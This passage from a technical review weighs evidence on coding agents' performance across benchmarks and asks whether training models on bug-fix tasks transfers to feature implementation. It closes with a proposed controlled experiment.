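| mini-SWE-agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 | $0.72 |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 | $1.15 |
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 | $1.14 |

CodeSpec resolves ten more tasks than OpenHands but only three more than mini-SWE-agent, which costs a little over half as much to run. Each of those three extra tasks costs about $4.70. Even the best scaffold leaves 86% of tasks unresolved.

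The smaller differences may be noise. On the 30 Lite tasks, CodeSpec resolved nine and mini-SWE-agent seven. OpenHands with the same model resolved six in this study and eight on Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard, so two runs of nominally the same configuration also differed by two. On a third set of 100 tasks, mini-SWE-agent is listed with 24 successes and CodeSpec 17, although Wang and colleagues write that CodeSpec resolved the most on every set. The 24 may be a misprint, because it would leave mini-SWE-agent with only one success on the other 100 tasks, where the other scaffolds had eight to eleven.

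CodeSpec also offers a rough test of whether lost references are the main problem. If they are, the architecture checks alone should help a lot. On Lite, the passed rate was 62.6% with no checks, 64.0% with only architecture checks, 66.6% with only behaviour checks, and 70.7% with both. The behaviour checks seem to matter at least as much as the architecture checks, but each figure has a standard error of five or six points, and DeepSeek's failures may differ from Opus's.

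*LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long proposals for large software systems, found that scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. The share of a proposal's sections completed had a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 62% across four models in the same scaffold and 24% across scaffolds with the same model. This comparison depends on how different the chosen models are. The two best agents, both using Claude Opus 5, resolved 14% of the tasks.

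### Do agents fail at bug fixes in the same ways?

Some of the same errors occur on SWE-bench. LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Lite (SWE-agent)* reports frequent TypeErrors and AttributeErrors, as well as trouble with edge cases and the internal logic of libraries, in a run where the model solved 49.3% of the tasks. This is a vendor's summary, not a controlled study, but it suggests that agents also guess at interfaces when resolving issues.

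The data company Snorkel AI analysed 195 attempts by Claude Opus 5 at difficult software tasks and identified 77 root causes of failure. Of these, 27 were reasoning errors, 14 were badly formatted output, 10 were planning errors, and tool use and verification accounted for eight each. These categories can't be matched with Python's error types, since a planning mistake could lead to any of those errors.

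In an earlier analysis, Snorkel AI classified about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models on its own coding benchmark. Successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in how well the agent recovered from errors, rather than whether it avoided them. Runs averaged more than two errors, so an agent has to recover repeatedly, and it has more chances to fail on a long task.

Agents could score much lower on features simply because longer code contains more faults. Suppose an agent leaves an unnoticed fault in one of every 200 lines, whatever the task. A 14-line fix, the average length in SWE-bench Verified, would have no faults 93% of the time (0.995¹⁴), compared with 8% for a 500-line feature. Real faults aren't spread so evenly, but the example shows that features can be much harder than fixes even if the kinds of error are the same.

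None of these studies classifies one model's errors on both kinds of task. NameErrors may well be rarer in bug fixes, where most of the imports are already in place. Researchers could check this by running Opus 4.5 on both benchmarks with the same scaffold, recording the first error in each failed task, and reading the trajectory to find its cause.

Agents can have trouble building on their own earlier work, which a single bug fix doesn't require. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests ten coding agents on 73 tasks in which a feature grows over two to ten stages, and each later stage starts from the code the agent has already written. The agents complete the first stage in 62.7% of cases but end with a fully working feature in only 28.5%.

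Part of this drop is expected because the agent has to get every stage right. If it had an independent 62.7% chance at each stage, it would complete two stages 39% of the time and three stages 25%. So the drop doesn't prove that the agents' own code made the later stages harder. Having the agents attempt the same later stages starting from the developers' code would test this.

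## Does getting better at fixing issues make a model better at adding features?

If agents make many of the same mistakes on fixes and features, training on fixes should also help them add features. But the claim that the two abilities are related can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

This question may be about whether models that are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Checking that only requires scores on both tasks for enough models. Across the seven models with both scores, the correlation between success on SWE-bench Verified's one-to-four-hour fixes and on FeatureBench Lite is about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But newer models are better at almost everything, so this correlation could appear even if training a model to fix issues didn't make it better at adding features.

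This question may be about transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on the other. To show transfer, researchers have to train a model to fix issues and compare its scores on feature implementation before and after.

Or they may mean that fixing issues and adding features draw on the same skills, such as finding the relevant code. Researchers can test this by studying what agents do on each task, or by changing one aspect of the training data at a time. Even if the tasks share skills, training on one won't necessarily improve the other, because a model that has already mastered those skills won't gain much from more practice.

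A model can score low on a feature benchmark even if training on issues made it better at adding features. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, resolves 11.0% of FeatureBench, but if it would have resolved only 4% without any training on issues, that training nearly tripled its score. A rise in scores between models doesn't prove that training on issues helped, either. Opus 4.7 scored more than twice as high on FeatureBench Lite as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tied, but Anthropic has not disclosed enough about the models' training to determine why.

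### The Django experiment

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, argue that training for SWE-bench mostly produces models that are good at SWE-bench. They tested this on Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, because any general gain in repository skills should show up there. They built three tasks:

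- In method generation, the model gets a source file with one method's body missing, along with the method's signature and a description, and writes the body.
- In method completion, it gets the file up to about halfway through a method and writes the rest.
- In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the output of the failing tests, and returns a corrected method.

Each task has 359 test methods with a median length of four lines. The model answers in one response without tools, and Django's own tests check the result. Shibaev and colleagues also used 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

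They compared seven public models, all trained on records of agents resolving issues, with the models their developers started from. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after that training. The SWE-bench scores come from the developers' reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Qwen2.5-Coder-32B* | | | | | |
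| OpenHands LM 32B | 7.0 → 37.2 | 64.1 → 66.6 | 60.2 → 48.8 | 47.4 → 13.9 | 28.2 → 25.8 |
| Skywork-SWE | 7.0 → 38.0 | 64.1 → 68.8 | 60.2 → 57.7 | 47.4 → 41.8 | 28.2 → 27.3 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 7.0 → 40.2 | 64.1 → 66.6 | 60.2 → 55.2 | 47.4 → 40.1 | 28.2 → 25.2 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 7.0 → 34.4 | 64.1 → 67.4 | 60.2 → 58.2 | 47.4 → 40.7 | 28.2 → 29.6 |
| *From Qwen2.5-Coder-7B* | | | | | |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | 1.8 → 19.0 | 52.9 → 54.9 | 51.0 → 41.2 | 17.8 → 15.0 | 15.2 → 17.3 |
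| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 1.8 → 15.2 | 52.9 → 5.9 | 51.0 → 2.2 | 17.8 → 1.7 | 15.2 → 6.7 |
| *From Qwen3-32B* | | | | | |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 23.0 → 42.2 | 67.4 → 67.7 | 43.5 → 44.3 | 46.8 → 51.3 | 61.0 → 60.1 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and ten rose. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that there is little transfer. They write that five of the seven models got worse on most of the tests, but their table shows this for only four.

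None of the tasks is a feature addition. Method generation comes closest, and six of the seven models improved on it, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. These gains are small (4.7 points is 17 methods), and the models all attempted the same methods, so their agreement adds little evidence. Writing a four-line method with a given signature is also far easier than adding a feature, and Opus 4.5 solves 88.0% of the method generation tasks.

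A bigger problem is that all six models based on Qwen2.5-Coder got worse at repairing methods in the Django tasks, even though their SWE-bench scores rose by 13 to 33 points. If the Django tasks can miss such a large improvement in fixing bugs, they could also miss one in adding features.

They probably missed it because the models had learned to work as agents and now had to answer without tools. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its answers in tags that the grading program couldn't read. Across the three Django tasks, the average score fell from 52.4% to 43.1%, and most of the drop came from this model and OpenHands LM 32B, the two that sometimes failed to follow the instructions. But Shibaev and colleagues attribute 52.8% of the new failures to mistakes more substantial than formatting, such as code that runs but gives the wrong result.

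They also gave four of the models the SWE-agent scaffold and ten steps to complete each method generation task. The two that had trained on issues did much better there than the models they came from:

| Model | No scaffold (%) | SWE-agent, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

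Shibaev and colleagues point out that the 32B models do better without the scaffold, and that SWE-agent-LM-32B reaches only 63.5% even with 75 steps. That is a good reason not to use an agent for a four-line method, but a feature spread over many files usually requires one, so the scores with the scaffold are more relevant here. They suggest that skill at fixing issues transfers to adding features, although the starting models may simply have run out of steps, and Shibaev and colleagues did not test them with 75.

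In a second experiment, they trained two Qwen models themselves on 3,180 Django methods, one task at a time. The scores are again percentages.

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, no training | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| 32B, generation | 71.0 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| 32B, completion | 66.0 | 74.7 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| 32B, repair | 69.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 25.5 |
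| 7B, no training | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| 7B, generation | 58.2 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| 7B, completion | 19.8 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| 7B, repair | 55.7 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 15.0 |

Every model improved on the task it was trained on, but 13 of the 18 scores on other tasks fell. However, training on repair improved generation in both models, by 5.0 and 2.8 points, which is about 70% and 50% of the gain from training on generation itself. Training on generation made both models worse at repair. The differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, but they suggest that practice at fixing code may help with writing it, even when the reverse isn't true.

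Shayanfar and colleagues cite this study to warn teams that gains on one coding benchmark may not carry over to another. The study supports that warning, but it is weak evidence about adding features in particular.

### Can issue-trained agents build libraries?

Commit-0 comes closer to feature work. The agent gets a Python library with the function bodies removed and has to write all of them. This takes much more code than writing a Django method, though the agent doesn't have to fit its work into a project that already runs.

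Two papers that share an author tested issue-trained agents on Commit-0's Lite set. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) introduced SWE-Play, a training set in which language models invent software projects and the tasks within them. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for simple training tasks that would help with several kinds of coding work. Both papers started from Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the agents' Commit-0 scores in per cent.

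| Training data | 7B model, Xie and colleagues | 32B model, Xie and colleagues | 32B model, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 8.34 | 6.62 |
| SWE-Gym (issues) | 8.61 | 9.58 | 7.19 |
| R2E-Gym (issues) | 9.25 | 11.56 | 9.45 |
| SWE-smith (issues) | 9.32 | 12.38 | 7.50 |
| SWE-Play (several kinds of task) | 10.42 | 13.95 | 10.42 |

All nine scores for issue-trained models are higher than the starting model's. The 7B model trained on SWE-smith appears to be the same SWE-agent-LM-7B that collapsed on the Django tasks. It nearly doubled the starting model's score when working as an agent on a larger task.

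Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that issue-trained models generalise poorly, because these models gain little on Commit-0 and the model trained on varied tasks does better. Those results justify criticising training only on issues, but they don't rule out some transfer from fixing issues to adding features.

The size of the individual gains is uncertain. The two papers' scores for the untrained 32B model differ by 1.7 points, which is more than SWE-Gym's gain in either paper. SWE-smith's gain is 4.0 points in one and 0.9 in the other. The consistent direction of the gains is more convincing, but every gain in a column is measured from the same starting score, so if that score was low by chance, all of them are too large.

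There is also evidence that issue training can make a model worse at writing tests. On SWT-Bench, an agent has to write tests that reproduce a reported issue. Xie and colleagues report that a 32B model solved 9.0% of the verified tasks before issue training, 2.8% after training on SWE-Gym, 4.4% after R2E-Gym and 10.6% after SWE-smith. Losing some ability to write tests could hurt feature work too, since an agent that can't see the official tests has to check its own code.

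### Equal amounts of training

R2E-Gym has 3,321 training examples and SWE-Gym has 491, so the Commit-0 table can't show which type of task teaches more. Both papers also trained the 7B model on smaller sets of similar size:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Commit-0 Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Xie and colleagues* | | |
| None | 1.8 | 4.80 |
| 491 issues | 10.6 | 8.61 |
| 500 function-generation tasks | 7.8 | 9.25 |
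| 500 dependency searches | 6.4 | 9.25 |
| *Zhu and colleagues* | | |
| None | 1.8 | 5.21 |
| 213 issues | 11.0 | 6.81 |
| 280 project-building tasks | 8.6 | 7.50 |

In function generation, the agent rewrites a function whose body is missing, and in project building, it adds functionality to a new project step by step. One measure of transfer is the gain from training on issues divided by the gain from training on new code. On Commit-0, this ratio is 86% (3.81/4.45) for Xie and colleagues and 70% (1.60/2.29) for Zhu and colleagues. In the other direction, training on new code produced 68% and 74%, respectively, of the SWE-bench gain from training on issues.

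The results from the dependency-search task suggest a more modest explanation for these figures than strong transfer in both directions. In that task, the agent finds every function or class that a given function calls and adds comments to them. The agent writes no working code, yet training on this task improved the Commit-0 score exactly as much as training on function generation did.

So the model probably learned more about acting as an agent than about writing features. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B edited the right file in only 4.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. After training on the 491 issues, it did so in 48.2%. A model like Opus 4.5 can already find files and use its tools, so it would probably gain much less from the same training.

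The issue data may also be at a disadvantage because its 491 examples come from only 11 repositories, while the 552 examples in the full function-generation set cover 306. Xie and colleagues found that training on more repositories helps even when the number of examples stays the same. The model that produces the examples matters too. When they trained on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns, the trained model stopped calling tools. Joining the two turns solved the problem.

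Zhu and colleagues' results for mixed data are harder to interpret. Adding the 280 project-building tasks to the 213 issues left the SWE-bench score at 11.0%. When they also added 211 examples of test writing and library building, the score rose to 17.0%. They attribute the gain to the variety of tasks, but the training set had also grown by 43%. Its size doesn't seem to fully explain the gain, since adding the 280 project-building tasks had not helped.

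### Which skills do the tasks share?

Xie and colleagues studied 200 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each task. About 70% of its actions went into reasoning, exploring the repository and writing code, and the distribution was similar for fixing issues, writing tests and building libraries.

They also describe agents' exploration commands as highly similar across tasks, but this is less true of library building. The text-search command `grep` accounts for 35.4% of exploration commands on SWE-bench and 5.3% on Commit-0, where agents mostly list directories and look for files by name. This is probably because an agent fixing a bug has to find the fault, while one building a library needs an overview of what is missing. Adding a feature to an existing project probably takes some of both kinds of exploration.

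Xie and colleagues then varied the training data to see what makes it useful, testing each version on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. When they trained the model to find a function and describe a planned fix in a message instead of writing the plan into the file, performance on SWE-bench collapsed. Training on self-contained programming problems also transferred poorly, even when the problems were placed inside a dummy repository. Longer examples helped more than the same number of short ones.

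These tests all measure transfer to issue resolution, so we can't tell from them which skills carry over to adding features. They do show that transfer depends on practising the same way of working, which is consistent with the poor results on Django when agents had to answer without tools.

### Training directly on features

With its 14,000 training tasks, SWE-Dev has far more data on features than the experiments above. Du and colleagues used it to train four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on example solutions. The scores are percentages before and after training:

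| Model size | Easy feature tasks | Hard feature tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.4 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 4.4 |
| 1.5B | 8.1 → 18.2 | 1.2 → 7.6 |
| 3B | 15.9 → 27.5 | 5.3 → 12.5 |
| 7B | 25.7 → 36.9 | 6.7 → 18.9 |

On the hard tasks, the trained 7B model does about as well as GPT-4o, which scores 19.1%. These scores are probably not resolved rates, but the gains show that small models can get much better at adding features to projects they did not train on.

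Du and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the 7B model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward equal to the share of tests they passed. With 2,000 training tasks, this raised its score on hard tasks to 12.3%, compared with 9.8% for training on example solutions to the same tasks. But when the model had three attempts at each easy task, its score fell from 33.4% to 32.7%. The reward may have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve without helping it solve many new ones.

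In a third experiment, one copy of the 7B model divided up the work and another wrote the code. Training both copies raised their score on hard tasks from 7.4% to 12.7%.

Du and colleagues report the trained models' scores only on SWE-Dev's own tasks, so their results can't show whether training on feature tasks helps a model resolve issues. The training set-up may also limit transfer to issue resolution. Except in the two-model experiment, the model receives the relevant code and writes its solution in a single response, so it doesn't practice exploring a repository or running tests.

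### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with one model that already uses its tools well, so that general practice as an agent can't account for most of the gain. The researchers would keep one copy unchanged and train four others:

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| Control | Searching repositories and adding comments |
| Issue-only | Resolving issues |
| Feature-only | Adding features |
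| Mixed | Half issues, half features |

The four models would train on the same total number of tokens, not the same number of examples, because SWE-Play examples average 39,121 tokens and SWE-Gym examples average 18,377. The issues and features would come from the same projects, and the same stronger model would write all the example solutions in the same scaffold.

All five copies would then attempt new issues and new features from other projects. The two sets of test tasks would match in size and in the kinds of information they give the agent. If F is the resolved rate on features, the share of feature-specific improvement that comes from training on issues is

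transfer ratio = (F_issue − F_control) / (F_feature − F_control)

Suppose the control resolves 20% of the features, the feature-only copy 30% and the issue-only copy 26%. The issue-only copy gains 6 points over the control and the feature-only copy gains 10, a ratio of 6/10, so training on issues provides 60% of the benefit of training on features. If the issue-only copy also resolves 20%, nothing transfers beyond general agent skills. The ratio means little unless the feature-only copy clearly beats the control. In Xie and colleagues' Commit-0 results, function generation and dependency search both score 9.25%, so there is no feature-specific gain to use as a baseline.

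Comparing the mixed copy with the feature-only copy would help developers decide what to train on. If the mixed copy does better on features despite training on only half as many, then training on issues adds something useful that training on features doesn't. The same formula with issue scores would measure transfer from features to issues.

Researchers would need about 1,100 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in score from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, if the copies attempted different tasks. Giving every copy the same tasks would reduce that number, but FeatureBench's 200 tasks would probably still be too few. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can produce models with different scores.
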